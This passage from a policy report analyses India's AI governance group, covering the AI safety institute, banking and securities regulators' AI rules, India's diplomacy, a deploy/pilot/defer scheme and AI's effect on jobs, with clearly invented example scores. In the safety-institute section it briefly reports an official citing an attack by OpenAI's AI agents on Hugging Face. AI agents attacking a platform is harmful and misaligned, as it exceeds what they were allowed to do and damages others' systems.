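The government announced the institute in January 2025. It chose a hub-and-spoke model, in which a central office works with universities, research institutes and companies. The IndiaAI Mission would "incubate" the institute, and these partners would carry out projects under the mission's safe and trusted AI pillar, according to IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025). This arrangement is cheaper than building a large laboratory and lets the government use researchers who already work elsewhere. But the hub needs enough specialists of its own to choose the right tests, compare the partners' results and respond quickly when a new AI model comes out.

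Ravindran's committee had large ambitions for the institute. Besides testing systems and drafting standards, the institute was to:

- explain to companies how existing laws apply to AI;
- forecast the effects of AI on privacy, competition and labour;
- represent India in the international network of AI safety institutes;
- send TPEC and the coordinating group risk assessments, policy recommendations and updates on whether companies were complying.

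The forecasts on labour would be especially useful, given that TPEC has no labour economist. The committee also recommended a dedicated secretariat.

The government has described the institute's status inconsistently. The Guidelines called it "recently established" in November 2025, and in March 2026 the government magazine New India Samachar (2026) wrote as if it were already at work. But on 29 July, *India Approves 58 AI Centres of Excellence, 543 Data Labs* (2026), a news agency report on a minister's written reply to Parliament, described the institute as still "being established".

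In October Sudeep Shrivastava, the IndiaAI Mission's chief operating officer, said 13 projects were in place under the safe and trusted AI pillar. The mission intended to add more after the "formal constitution" of the institute, according to Business Standard's *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (2026). A few days earlier the Hindustan Times had published an opinion piece titled *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026).

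The most likely explanation is that officials sometimes use the institute's name for the network of projects, which exists, and sometimes for a formal organisation, which apparently did not exist in early October. The Guidelines mention projects on reducing bias, protecting privacy, explaining AI decisions and "machine unlearning", which means removing the influence of particular data from a trained model. Such tools can help developers build better systems, but the AIGEG can't use them to find out whether a foreign company's newly released model can break into a bank's computer systems.

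The money is also modest. If the 13 projects shared the pillar's entire budget, each would get about 1.6 crore rupees (16 million) over the mission's five years. That can pay for a small university team, but it wouldn't cover much testing of the most capable models, which takes specialist staff, a lot of computing power and often the developer's cooperation.

At the event where Shrivastava spoke, Mayank Vatsa, an AI researcher at IIT Jodhpur, complained that India had not produced "a single AI safety benchmark", meaning a standard set of tests for comparing systems. India needs its own benchmarks because a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may not refuse it in Tamil, and foreign tests for discrimination may not cover caste. Vatsa's claim seems too broad if it includes academic work, since Indian researchers have published test sets for caste bias. It is more convincing as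 a complaint that India lacks a recognised national standard.

News coverage and official announcements up to early December 2026 mention no AI model evaluation that the institute has published, and no risk assessment that it has sent to TPEC or the AIGEG. The institute may have shared some results privately. In principle, it could give the group evidence that TPEC can't, by running its own tests instead of relying on what developers report.

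Shrivastava said there was a "dire need" for proper AI regulation and guardrails, citing Anthropic's restricted Mythos model and an attack by OpenAI's AI agents on the platform Hugging Face. The AIGEG probably has to rely on the developers' own reports, foreign safety institutes and India's cybersecurity agencies for information about such cases. A formally constituted institute could check some of that information, but if it stays inside the IndiaAI Mission, its findings will reach the group through the same ministry that chairs TPEC and promotes the use of AI.

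## Coordinating ministries, sector regulators and India's position abroad

The AIGEG's first task is to coordinate policy across ministries, departments and sector regulators, though no regulator has a seat on the group. Several regulators had rules that affect AI before the group existed, and the banking and stock market regulators have written more since.

### What the regulators require

The rules differ in how directly they deal with AI and in whether anyone has to follow them.

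| Authority | Main measures that affect AI | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| Reserve Bank of India (banks and other lenders) | Guidance on managing the risks of models, December 2026 | No, though it supplements binding directions |
| Securities and Exchange Board of India, or SEBI (stock markets) | Duty to report AI systems, 2019; responsibility for AI tools, February 2025; detailed guidelines in preparation | The first two are |
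| Insurance Regulatory and Development Authority of India (insurers) | General rules on cybersecurity, outsourcing and the treatment of policyholders | Yes, but not written specifically for AI |
| Telecom regulator (TRAI) and telecom department | Order to detect spam with AI, 2023; standard for testing AI systems for fairness, 2023 | The order is; the standard is voluntary |
| Health authorities | Ethical guidelines for AI in medicine, 2023; licensing of medical software | Only the licensing |

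The Reserve Bank has gone furthest. On 3 December 2026 it issued guidance on the risks of "models", a term that covers AI as well as simpler tools, according to EconoTimes' *RBI Issues Model-Risk Guidance Covering AI and Third-Party Systems* (2026). The first draft of the guidance, in August 2024, covered only models used in lending. In August 2025 a Reserve Bank committee published a report on AI in finance with 26 recommendations, according to Storyboard18's *RBI unveils FREE-AI framework to drive ethical AI adoption in finance* (2025). A much wider draft of the guidance followed on 24 June 2026.

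That draft, the Reserve Bank's *Guidance on Regulatory Principles for Model Risk Management, 2026* (2026), treats even a spreadsheet as a model if a bank uses it to set interest rates. Under the draft, banks should list every model they use, rank each one by risk and review the ranking at least once a year. A board committee should approve the riskiest models before staff use them. For AI, banks should also test for bias, guard against made-up answers and have a "kill switch". Banks should tell customers when they are dealing with AI and let them ask for a human.

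EconoTimes reported that the final guidance keeps the main duties, including board approval of high-risk models and human power to overrule or switch off an AI system. The Reserve Bank has said that further requirements for AI may follow. The June draft used "should" rather than "must", and binding Reserve Bank directions prevail over it in a conflict. Banks would still be unwise to treat the guidance as optional, because the Reserve Bank inspects them and can follow up on poor risk controls. The Data Security Council of India, which has a seat on the group's expert committee, drew the same conclusion from the draft. "The era of informal AI adoption is over," it told financial firms in its *Brief on RBI’s Draft Guidance on Regulatory Principles for Model Risk Management* (2026).

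SEBI started earlier and has firmer rules, but they are much less detailed. Since 2019 it has required brokers and other market firms to report the AI systems they use. The National Stock Exchange reminded its members of this duty on 1 April 2026, according to IndiaLaw's *NSE Circular on AI/ML Reporting* (2026). The professional journal Chartered Secretary (2026) explained that firms that use no AI must report that too, and that the exchange can penalise any firm that doesn't file.

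In February 2025 SEBI made firms that use AI "solely responsible" for the security of the data, the system's output and compliance with the law, even if they bought the tool from someone else, according to Lexplosion's *SEBI issues guidelines on AI usage*. It is less clear what precautions a firm should take. SEBI proposed principles on this in June 2025, with a lighter regime for uses that don't directly affect customers, according to Rediff's *Sebi Proposes AI/ML Guidelines for Securities Markets*. On 15 November 2026 its chairman, Tuhin Kanta Pandey, said detailed guidelines would come soon and would cover disclosure, accountability and human supervision of critical decisions, according to Prokerala's *SEBI to issue AI usage guidelines for capital markets* (2026). SEBI was still preparing them six days later, according to Business Today's *SEBI's AI rules* (2026).

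In the other sectors, AI mostly comes under more general rules. An insurer that uses AI to settle claims has to follow the same rules on cybersecurity and fair treatment as one that doesn't. TRAI ordered telecom companies in 2023 to use AI against spam calls and messages, and in February 2025 it required them to analyse calling patterns more closely. The financial regulators, by contrast, mainly try to control how companies use AI. The telecom department's fairness standard, also from 2023, gives developers a voluntary method for testing their systems.

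Health has a similar mix of advisory and binding rules. The Indian Council of Medical Research published advisory ethical guidelines in 2023 on matters such as consent, safety and accountability. The drug regulator licenses software that qualifies as a medical device, such as a program that checks scans for tumours, and in October 2025 it published draft guidance on how the licensing rules apply. A hospital chatbot that only books appointments would probably not need a licence.

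### One loan application, several authorities

Suppose a bank buys a language model from a foreign developer through an Indian software firm. The model reads applicants' payslips, bank statements and letters, then recommends approving the application, rejecting it or sending it to a loan officer. A self-employed tailor applies for a loan to buy sewing machines, and the model recommends rejection because her income is irregular.

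There is a good case for letting banks try such systems, because a model that can interpret untidy records might approve people whom an ordinary credit score would exclude. The Reserve Bank's governor, Sanjay Malhotra, told bankers in August 2026 that AI could transform lending and bring more people into the financial system (IANS, 2026). But the tailor's application involves at least three authorities, and none of them supervises the model's developer.

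The Data Protection Board enforces the Digital Personal Data Protection Act, which makes a bank responsible for what a software firm working for it does with customers' records. Under the government's timetable of November 2025, most of the act's duties begin only in May 2027. The Reserve Bank also has rules on customer data and proposed more in July 2026. The proposed rules would require each bank to have a board-level committee on data and would cover sharing data with outside companies, according to ANI's *RBI's New Data Governance Rules for Banks, NBFCs* (2026).

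These two sets of duties could conflict. Once the data protection act is fully in force, the tailor will be able to ask the bank to erase records it no longer needs, unless a law requires the bank to keep them. Under the Reserve Bank's June draft, however, banks should document AI models well enough for others to reproduce their results, and keep the documentation for at least ten years after retiring a model. If the bank had trained the model further on old loan applications, including hers, it might want to keep them so that the results could be reproduced. It isn't clear that non-binding guidance would be a sufficient legal reason to refuse her request.

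The Reserve Bank clearly has authority over the credit decision. Malhotra said in August that final accountability lies with the bank and not the algorithm (Raj, 2026, *RBI Governor on AI Adoption*). Under the June draft, the bank should check whether the model treats some groups of customers unfairly and be able to explain its results, with a higher standard for important decisions. If it can't fully explain the results, it should check them in other ways or restrict the model's use.

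The bank largely determines how strict these checks are, because it decides how risky the model is. Dhruv Garg, a lawyer who founded the Indian Governance and Policy Project, told ThePrint that all lenders should have to class certain lending algorithms as high-risk and that there should be standard tests (*A human firmly in the loop*, 2026). He has a point, since a bank saves itself work by ranking its own model as low-risk. The tailor may not be able to get such a mistake corrected either. She can complain to the bank, but the Reserve Bank's ombudsman has traditionally not taken complaints about a lender's commercial judgement, and the bank could argue that refusing her loan was a commercial judgement.

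The Reserve Bank doesn't supervise the software firm or the foreign developer as AI suppliers, so it has to influence them through the bank's contract. The June draft says the contract should include technical documents that give a reasonable understanding of the model, audit rights for both the bank and its supervisor, and terms for ending the arrangement. The bank should test the model itself even if the supplier has certified it. If the supplier won't disclose enough, the bank should limit its use.

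This works well when the supplier needs the bank's business, but a small cooperative bank can hardly expect one of the world's largest AI companies to open its records for an audit. The bank could refuse to buy, but its competitors might accept the same terms. The draft also warns about dependence on a few suppliers and about updates that change how a model behaves. A single bank can do little about that dependence. If dozens of banks use the same model and an update makes it stricter with self-employed applicants, people like the tailor could be rejected almost everywhere at once.

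MeitY is the natural ministry to deal with AI developers, but the developers' position in Indian law is unsettled. Aryan reported that officials expected the group to push for a legal framework covering companies that build language models and chatbots. The framework could settle the developers' position if it gave them duties to the businesses that buy their models as well as to the public.

**A security breach.** If attackers steal the loan applications, the bank has to report to several authorities. CERT-In, the national cybersecurity agency, requires a report within six hours of discovery. The Reserve Bank also expects banks to report serious cyber incidents within hours. When the remaining data protection duties take effect, the bank will also have to notify the Data Protection Board and the people affected. The software firm may also have to report to CERT-In. The same few people at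 the bank may have to write all the bank's reports while they are still trying to stop the attack.

The opposite problem arises when a model gets worse without anyone breaking in. The rules on data breaches don't cover an update that causes unfair rejections. The bank should notice through its own monitoring, but it has little reason to warn other banks. The AI incident database that the Guidelines recommended could help if banks reported such failures and the Reserve Bank could see who else used the model.

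### How much should the group harmonise?

The loan example suggests several useful tasks for the group that need no new law. It could get the authorities to agree on one form for reporting a breach, sent to all of them at once. This should be relatively easy to start, because CERT-In belongs to MeitY. The group could also ask the data protection and banking authorities to state together how long banks may keep training data. And it could have the expert committee draft standard contract terms for AI suppliers, so that a small bank could ask for the same documents as a large one.

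The group's membership isn't quite right for banking. The finance ministry's two members are the Chief Economic Adviser and the secretary for economic affairs, but the ministry's Department of Financial Services handles policy on banks and insurers. The Financial Stability and Development Council, an older body chaired by the finance minister, may be a better place for talks with financial regulators. Its members include the heads of the Reserve Bank, SEBI and the insurance regulator, as well as MeitY's secretary. The AIGEG could decide what it wants from the regulators and have the secretary raise it there.

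It is more doubtful that the group should go further and seek common AI rules for all sectors. Sector regulators know their industries best. Mistakes by AI systems that decide loans and those that read medical scans can do very different harm, from the loss of a business to a death, and judging the two systems requires very different evidence. The Reserve Bank also has inspectors who know how banks make loans and what their records look like. A central body would need years to build similar knowledge.

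Regulators can act quickly on AI, but leaving it to them doesn't guarantee speed. The Reserve Bank went from its June draft to final guidance in less than six months, while MeitY's consultation paper on AI regulation was late. But SEBI had still not finished its guidelines about 17 months after it proposed them.

The argument for more central control is that separate rules diverge, and companies don't always fit into one sector. A large financial group may own a bank, a brokerage and an insurer, and offer one chatbot to all their customers. If the chatbot suggests a deposit, a share and an insurance policy in one conversation, that conversation falls under three regulators. A binding SEBI rule makes the brokerage solely responsible for the output. The Reserve Bank sets out much more detailed expectations for the bank, but as guidance. The group could end up keeping three sets of records for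 one system, or applying the strictest rules to everything.

ThePrint reported that Garg warned of "conflicting standards" and wanted the Reserve Bank's rules to be consistent with MeitY's Guidelines. Consistency would help with definitions, testing methods and paperwork. But regulators should not have to follow the Guidelines in favouring innovation where their own laws require them to protect depositors or patients. The AIGEG would do better to standardise what companies have to report and let each regulator decide how much risk is acceptable.

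No public evidence shows that the AIGEG took part in the Reserve Bank's or SEBI's work on AI, though the regulators may have consulted MeitY or individual members privately. The Reserve Bank's guidance still gives the group a practical starting point, because other regulators could reuse its terms for supplier contracts.

### Who speaks for India abroad

The group is also supposed to "develop and oversee India's position and strategy" on AI governance. In 2026, three officials from two ministries represented the country at major meetings.

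| Meeting | Who spoke for India | Seat on the AIGEG? |
|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica summit, June | MeitY's secretary | Yes, as convener |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, Geneva, 6–7 July | Minister of state for external affairs | No |
| G20 innovation meeting, September | MeitY's minister of state | Yes, as vice-chair |

In February 2026 India joined Pax Silica, a US-led partnership on the supply chains for AI, computer chips and critical minerals. At the June summit India raised the suspension of some of Anthropic's models, and the United States assured it that trusted partners would have access, according to a headline in ThePrint. MeitY's secretary made the request, which was a practical one because India depends on foreign AI.

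The Geneva meeting was broader, because the UN General Assembly had set up the dialogue as a forum for all countries and the agenda included safety, human rights and the gap between rich and poor countries in AI. Kirti Vardhan Singh, a junior foreign minister, led the Indian delegation, according to ANI's *India at UN's First AI Governance Dialogue* (2026). The foreign ministry normally leads at the UN, and it has had a division for new and strategic technologies since 2020.

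Governments normally send different representatives to different forums, and these representatives needn't contradict one another, but India's incentives differ between forums. In Pax Silica, India benefits from belonging to a small circle of trusted partners. At the UN, where it likes to speak for developing countries, it has reason to argue that access to advanced AI shouldn't depend on such membership. India can pursue both aims, but someone has to decide which matters more when they conflict.

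It is unknown whether the AIGEG set a common position for the three meetings. It has published no position paper showing one, though governments often keep their negotiating instructions confidential. A common position is harder to arrange because the foreign ministry is not in the group, so MeitY has to seek its views separately, and because India has no single written strategy linking technology and foreign policy.

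The government's changing views on regulation at home also make the task harder. MeitY's secretary announced the plan to draft AI regulation two days after the Geneva dialogue ended. Business Standard reported that in October the IndiaAI Mission's chief operating officer argued that India must take part in international talks on AI safety rules. On 23 October Vaishnaw said that the risks of AI now warranted a law, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026). A diplomat who had told other governments in the summer that India saw no need for an AI law would have had to explain the change by autumn.

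The second UN dialogue is due in New York in May 2027. Before then, the AIGEG could invite the foreign ministry to help it write a short position on whether India wants binding international rules, what tests it expects developers to pass, and what access to advanced models it wants for itself and for poorer countries.

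## Sorting AI uses into deploy, pilot and defer

The AIGEG's eighth task is to decide which uses of AI India is ready for. MeitY suggested sorting them into "deploy", "pilot" and "defer" but did not define the three classes. Agarwal (2026) described the classes in the finance ministry's original version as uses that India could adopt immediately, test first or delay (*Eco Survey suggests AI Economic Council for India*).

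MeitY named four tests of readiness, again without definitions. The most natural reading is:

- **Data availability.** Developers have enough suitable data to build the system and check it under Indian conditions.
- **Skills.** The people who use the system know how to run it and can spot its mistakes.
- **Legal frameworks.** The law makes clear what the system may do and who is responsible if it causes harm.
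- **Capacity for labour adjustment.** Workers who lose tasks to AI can realistically retrain or find other work.

None of the four tests measures how well the AI works or how much good it does, so a use could in theory pass them all with a model that is often wrong. Because MeitY dropped the economists' net-benefit principle, the group would have to consider accuracy and benefits on its own initiative.

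### The economists' reasoning

The classes and tests come from the principle "Sequencing over Speed" in chapter 14 of the Economic Survey. The Survey recommended phasing in AI mainly to protect jobs. It also argued that India had some time to prepare, because past waves of automation had mostly helped workers at first and replaced them later.

They also argued that a late start can be an advantage. Early adopters abroad had committed to energy-intensive systems and huge spending without knowing where the revenue would come from. India could watch what happened to them and avoid commitments that are hard to undo.

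The chapter ends with a three-phase roadmap, which the economists summed up as "coordination first, capacity next, and binding policy leverage last". In the first phase, the government would get the institutions already announced up and running and encourage experiments with shared code, public datasets and small sector-specific models. In the medium term, it would use evidence from those experiments to expand selectively, and it would set regulatory duties for AI firms according to their size and sector. In the long term, it would aim to secure access to advanced chips and to build an education system and labour market that keep adapting.

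The roadmap's order for government policies doesn't fully fit the order in which the three classes place AI uses. If binding rules come last, nobody can enforce a "defer" decision in the early years, when the country is least ready. A use that needs new rules would also fail the legal test until the government wrote them.

### Readiness and risk are different things

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sorts AI by the harm it could do. It bans a few practices, such as some forms of social scoring, and places strict duties on high-risk systems, including many that select job applicants or assess borrowers. Chatbot providers mostly have to tell people that they are dealing with a machine, and the Act leaves most other uses alone. A company that meets its duties may sell a high-risk system even if few workers are ready for the consequences.

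Vaishnaw has contrasted India's approach with that of countries which believe "a law will ensure safety", according to Zee Business' *India to take techno-legal path on AI, prioritise innovation over regulation*. The AIGEG's scheme differs from the European one because it concerns timing, so an Indian use could move from "defer" to "deploy" after a training programme, even if the software stayed the same.

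The EU's Act treats an automated call centre that answers questions about phone bills as a low-risk use, and the company's main duty is to tell callers that they are talking to a machine. The Indian tests could place the same call centre in "defer", because many call-centre workers might lose their jobs and have no other work to move into.

They could also disagree in the other direction. According to Vikaspedia's *IndiaAI Mission strengthens AI driven governance through collaboration and innovation*, the mission has begun deploying face-matching software at the Union Public Service Commission, which recruits senior civil servants, to catch people who sit exams under false identities. The system might do well on readiness, since the commission has candidates' photographs and few people would lose work. But a false match could deny an honest candidate a career, so the system would do much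 worse under a scheme based on harm.

Elsewhere in the chapter, the economists said restrictions should be "non-negotiable" for uses such as facial recognition, predictive policing and software that infers emotions, and they wanted the safety institute to set the limits. MeitY didn't include those limits in the group's sorting task, so the group could approve a harmful use simply because the country was well prepared for it.

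### Three illustrations

Three invented cases, with invented scores, show how the tests might work. A score of 0 means not ready, 1 means partly ready and 2 means ready.

**Crop-disease advice by phone.** A farmer sends a photo of a damaged leaf or describes it in her own language, and an AI model suggests a treatment. Suppose developers have plenty of photos of diseased rice and wheat but few of minor crops (data: 1). Farmers can already use their phones, and government advisers can take the difficult cases (skills: 2). It isn't clear who pays if the model recommends the wrong pesticide and the crop dies (law: 1). There are too few advisers to visit every farm, so the service supplements their work instead of replacing it (labour: 2).

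**Chest X-rays in district hospitals.** A model checks scans for signs of tuberculosis and other diseases. Suppose developers have large collections of Indian scans (data: 2), but the hospitals have no radiologist and nobody on the staff can tell when the model is wrong (skills: 0). The drug regulator licenses medical software, though hospitals and developers may still dispute who is liable for a missed diagnosis (law: 1). Few jobs are at risk because the hospitals have hardly any staff doing this work (labour: 2).

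**Automated call centres.** A company replaces most of its agents with AI that talks to customers. It has years of recorded calls (data: 2) and good engineers (skills: 2), and existing contract and consumer law covers the AI's wrong answers well enough (law: 2). But the agents live in a town with few other office jobs, and nobody has planned any retraining (labour: 0).

MeitY didn't specify how the group should combine the test scores. Under one possible strict rule, a single 0 means "defer", a 2 on every test means "deploy", and anything else means "pilot". The group could instead average the scores, with "deploy" at 1.5 or above, "pilot" from 1 to just under 1.5, and "defer" below 1.

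| Illustration | Data | Skills | Law | Labour | Strict rule | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crop advice | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | Pilot | 1.5: deploy |
| Chest X-rays | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | Defer | 1.25: pilot |
| Call centres | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | Defer | 1.5: deploy |

All three results depend on the rule. The call centre changes most, from "defer" to "deploy", because averaging lets its good data and engineers make up for the lack of any plan for its workers. If the group counted the labour score twice, the call centre's average would fall to 1.2 and it would become a pilot, while the other two results would not change.

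The X-ray case shows a different problem with the strict rule. The hospital wants the software because radiologists are scarce, but it fails the skills test for the same reason. The places that need AI most could therefore be the last to get it. If a radiologist in another city checked the doubtful scans, the skills score might rise to 1, which would be enough for a pilot.

Failing different tests should probably have different consequences. If nobody in a hospital can spot the model's mistakes, patients are at risk from the first day, so that failure should be enough to stop general use. Patchy data is a good reason for a pilot, which can collect more. A failed labour test could lead to a slower rollout with retraining for workers, instead of a complete halt.

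The group would also need to define each use narrowly. "Call centres", for example, covers both resetting passwords and helping a customer whose bank account has been blocked by mistake, and a single class would be unlikely to suit both.

### Money for a few uses

Officials had a plan for AI funding before anyone could have sorted many AI uses. Vision IAS's *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies, tech oversight* (2026), a summary for civil-service exam candidates, covered the plan on 21 April, eight days after MeitY created the group. Aryan reported that most of the money would go to a few uses in health care, agriculture and education, with measurable results within 12 to 18 months. If that period began in April 2026, the results would be due between April and October 2027.

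EnterpriseAM, a business news service, described the plan more cautiously, saying the three sectors were "among the sectors being considered". An earlier national strategy had already named all three as priorities, along with smart cities and smart mobility, according to *AI laws and regulation in India*, a guide by the law firm CMS. There is no sign that officials used the four tests to pick the sectors, though the choices may well be sensible.

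Concentrating the money lets a few projects pay for proper trials, and a deadline makes it harder to keep a failing one going. But the deadline also favours uses whose benefits are quick and easy to count. A crop-advice service could go through two or three harvests in 18 months, while a school may need years to find out whether an AI tutor has helped its pupils. A project that counted only how many pupils used the tutor could report success and miss the harm to critical thinking that the economists feared.

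### What the government has done since

There is still no public sign that the AIGEG has produced a list of sorted AI uses, a scoring method or a funding decision. After the AI summit in February, the Cabinet Secretariat, which coordinates the ministries, collected 762 problems from 62 ministries and departments where AI might help, and passed them to MeitY. The group could sort these problems, but applying four tests to each would take more than 3,000 separate judgements.

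MeitY hasn't given a date for choosing projects from the list of 762 problems, according to EconoTimes' *India Identifies 762 Government Problem Statements for Potential AI Solutions* (2026). ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026) reported that the IndiaAI Mission's work had produced 62 prototypes and 20 deployed systems by August, but EconoTimes noted that the government had not matched these to the problems on the list.

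The mission already sorts projects through competitions. In one, it shortlisted 30 systems for pilots with ministries, states and public companies, according to Vikaspedia. It then chose five teams for national deployment, one each for health care, agriculture, governance, learning disabilities and climate change. By July, they were running pilots in several states. In another competition, on cancer care, the leading teams first had to pass an ethical review.

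This resembles the "pilot" and "deploy" classes, but the mission is choosing the best entries, not judging whether the country is ready for that kind of AI. The competition also has no equivalent of "defer", because a losing team gets no support from the mission but can still sell its product to a hospital.

The mission has continued to fund health projects. On 2 December, the mission and the National Cancer Grid, a network of cancer hospitals, invited new proposals for pilot grants of up to 50 lakh rupees (5 million) per team, according to webindia123's *IndiaAI Mission invites proposals for AI-based cancer care solutions* (2026). The grants fit the plan officials described in April, but the announcement does not link them to the AIGEG.

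A method developed by MeitY could also help with the data test. Hindustan Times reported that the handbook MeitY launched in October explains its Data Empowerment and Protection Architecture, a way to share training data while protecting privacy. If hospitals adopted this method, developers might find it easier to get scans from the districts where they want to sell their software.

### What "defer" could mean for a company

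Because "defer" carries no ban or licence requirement, a private company could launch a deferred product anyway. In a survey by the software company ServiceNow, 54% of Indian organisations were deploying AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with some independence), but only 22% had the governance frameworks to manage AI, according to The Pioneer's *Only 22% Indian firms have AI governance* (2026). ServiceNow surveyed only 350 leaders in India, and it has an interest in finding such a gap because it sells products for managing AI. Still, the survey suggests that companies are adopting AI before the group has classified anything.

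The government could give "defer" some practical effect by withholding contracts, public datasets and cheap computing power. In government hospitals, this could work almost as well as a ban on the X-ray software, though private hospitals could still buy it. A sector regulator could go further and write the classification into its own rules, if its statute allowed.

An informal request can also work on companies that depend on the state, since a defence supplier that relies on government orders, for example, would find it hard to refuse. In November, Business Standard's *Govt likely to push for use of domestic AI models* (2026) reported that the government might ask sectors such as defence and aerospace to prefer Indian models and avoid the most advanced foreign ones. That would sort AI by origin instead of readiness, but the method would be similar.

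The call centre is a much harder case. It may need nothing from the government, and if it serves an American bank, the bank can replace it with AI running in the United States. The Economic Survey describes the wider danger that foreign firms which once sent work to India might stop needing to. A "defer" label in Delhi can't keep those contracts in India, and it might hurt an Indian company trying to win them back with its own AI.

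Companies would probably advertise a "deploy" classification as government approval, although the four tests don't cover whether a particular product is accurate or safe. The group would need to make clear that the classification covers a kind of use and doesn't certify any company's software.

### Can officials keep up?

The best argument for sequencing is that it gives people time to prepare while mistakes are still small. A pilot in ten hospitals can reveal that nurses ignore the software's warnings, or that it fails on scans from old machines, before a thousand hospitals have bought it. India also has the most to decide about adoption. In CNA's *Global calls to slow AI advancement are growing* (2026), analysts said that wider use of AI and its consequences were a more immediate concern for India than the race to build the most powerful models.

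The main objection is that officials can't judge readiness as fast as the technology changes. A developer might replace a model twice in the year a committee spends studying it. Hindustan Times reported that MeitY has blamed new AI models for the delay to its consultation paper. Sorting hundreds of uses would be a much larger job than writing one paper, and every classification could go out of date.

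This objection is much stronger for some tests than for others. A new model might need far less local data than the old one, so a decision to defer crop advice for lack of photographs could be wrong within months. But the number of radiologists in a district, or of other jobs near a call centre, changes slowly whatever AI companies release. Better AI can also make the labour problem worse. A tool that helps call-centre agents this year might replace them next year, which would make an early "deploy" decision outdated.

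The group could deal with much of this by giving every classification an expiry date and publishing the test that a use had failed. Hospitals would then know whether to train staff or wait for a change in the law, and companies could challenge a judgement that a new model had made obsolete. The group would also be wise to start with AI that the government buys, such as software for public hospitals and farm advice lines. Ministries can find out fairly easily how ready their own staff are, and they can defer a use by not signing the contract yet.

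## Assessing the effect of AI on Indian jobs

The AIGEG has to estimate AI's effects on jobs for both its ten-year roadmap and its transition plans. For the roadmap, MeitY wants to know where the effects will be concentrated and how much work AI will automate (do in a worker's place) or augment (help the worker do). The transition plans must take into account informal work, meaning work without a written contract or social insurance.

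By early December 2026 there was no public sign that the group had produced a jobs assessment or transition plan. It had little government research to build on. In July 2024 the labour ministry's most senior official said the government had set up a taskforce on AI and the future of work, according to Inc42's *Labour Ministry Constitutes Taskforce To Study Impact Of AI*. But when an MP asked in August 2025 how many people AI had put out of work, the ministry relied on a NASSCOM report in its reply, according to the Ministry of Labour and Employment's *Impact of AI on Employment* (2025).

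That December, the ministry told Parliament it had not done a dedicated study of job losses from AI, according to Kashmir Life's *AI to Double India's Tech Talent Base by 2027*. It again cited NASSCOM, which expected the number of AI professionals to roughly double to more than 1.25 million by 2027. That forecast doesn't help estimate how many clerks or call-centre agents could lose their jobs.

### The economists' evidence

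The finance ministry's Economic Survey examined the problem in more depth, but nearly all its evidence came from abroad. It cited a Yale study that found no discernible disruption in the US labour market as a whole, and another study that found most Danish workers benefited from AI. It also cited work by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen as showing only a minor difference in job prospects between occupations with high and low exposure to AI. That summary understates the paper's best-known finding, a clear relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations.

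The economists also ran their own analysis of American office work, covering non-supervisory staff in professional, business and information services from March 2016 to July 2025. They tested whether the link between output and employment changed after December 2022, when chatbots such as ChatGPT had just become popular. They found that growth in output brought fewer additional jobs after that date than before, but found no comparable change in the rest of the private sector.

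The economists did not claim that AI caused this. The pandemic hiring boom in technology was ending at about the same time, and although they allowed for wages and interest rates, they couldn't rule out every other cause. The result is a reason to watch for growth that creates few jobs, even if there are no mass layoffs.

India has more to lose from such growth than a country with a shrinking workforce, because it has to find work for large numbers of young people. The economists also thought that using AI to help workers could raise productivity only so far, and that companies would have more reason to cut staff once they reached that limit.

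The economists were especially worried about the IT industry, which grew by doing foreign companies' work at lower cost. Low wages normally protect jobs from automation because a machine has to be very cheap to compete with a poorly paid worker, but they offer less protection once AI can do the same work for less. The economists therefore wanted the industry to move into more valuable work, turning India from the world's "back office" into one of its AI "front offices".

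### How to estimate which jobs AI will affect

Researchers usually begin with tasks, because AI can often do part of a job without being able to do all of it. An assessment for the group might have five steps:

1. List the tasks in each occupation and estimate how much working time each one takes.
2. Score each task for exposure to AI. In a widely used method by Eloundou and colleagues, a task is exposed if a language model could at least halve the time it takes without lowering the quality.
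3. Separate automation from augmentation. Economists at the International Labour Organization have done this by looking at the spread of scores within an occupation. If nearly all the tasks score high, AI could take over most of the job. If only some do, the worker will probably stay and use AI for those.
4. Multiply the results by the number of workers in each occupation.
5. Repeat the calculation for each district.

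The example below uses invented scores for an invented district with 100,000 workers. The last two columns show the automated and augmented working time converted into full-time jobs.

| Occupation | Workers | Time AI could automate | Time AI could augment | Automated work (full-time jobs) | Augmented work (full-time jobs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farm workers | 60,000 | 0% | 5% | 0 | 3,000 |
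| Shop and market sellers | 20,000 | 5% | 15% | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Clerks | 12,000 | 50% | 20% | 6,000 | 2,400 |
| Call-centre agents | 8,000 | 40% | 40% | 3,200 | 3,200 |
| **Total** | **100,000** | | | **10,200** | **11,600** |

AI could automate about 10% of the district's work and augment nearly 12%. Clerks and call-centre agents make up a fifth of the workforce but do 90% of the work that AI could automate. In a neighbouring district with 12,000 more call-centre agents and 12,000 fewer farm workers, AI could automate work equivalent to 15,000 full-time jobs, compared with 10,200 in the first district, a difference that a national average would not show.

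These figures don't predict job losses. Employers may take years to automate a task, or never do it, and demand can change in the meantime. If AI did 40% of the call centres' work and demand stayed the same, the centres would need 4,800 agents instead of 8,000. If lower prices brought them 50% more business, they would need 7,200.

The International Labour Organization's *India Employment Report 2024* estimated that nearly 90% of Indian workers were informally employed. Surveys can easily put these workers in the wrong occupation. For example, a woman who types invoices at home for several small firms may be recorded as a helper in her husband's shop.

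Suppose 6,000 of the district's 20,000 "sellers" are really typists and bookkeepers paid by the piece. Counting them as clerks would raise the group's estimate of automated work by about a quarter. But informality can also make the estimate too high. Suppose instead that 5,000 of the 12,000 clerks work in small shops and also serve customers and run errands, so AI could automate only 20% of their time.

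| Assumption | Automated work (full-time jobs) | Share of all work |
|---|---|---|
| The records are correct | 10,200 | 10.2% |
| 6,000 "sellers" are really clerks | 12,900 | 12.9% |
| 5,000 clerks have jobs that are harder to automate | 8,700 | 8.7% |

The estimate therefore ranges from 8.7% to 12.9%, although the AI is the same in all three cases. The group could narrow the range by interviewing a few thousand informal workers about their daily tasks. That would probably be more useful than refining the scores for software engineers, whose work researchers already know well.

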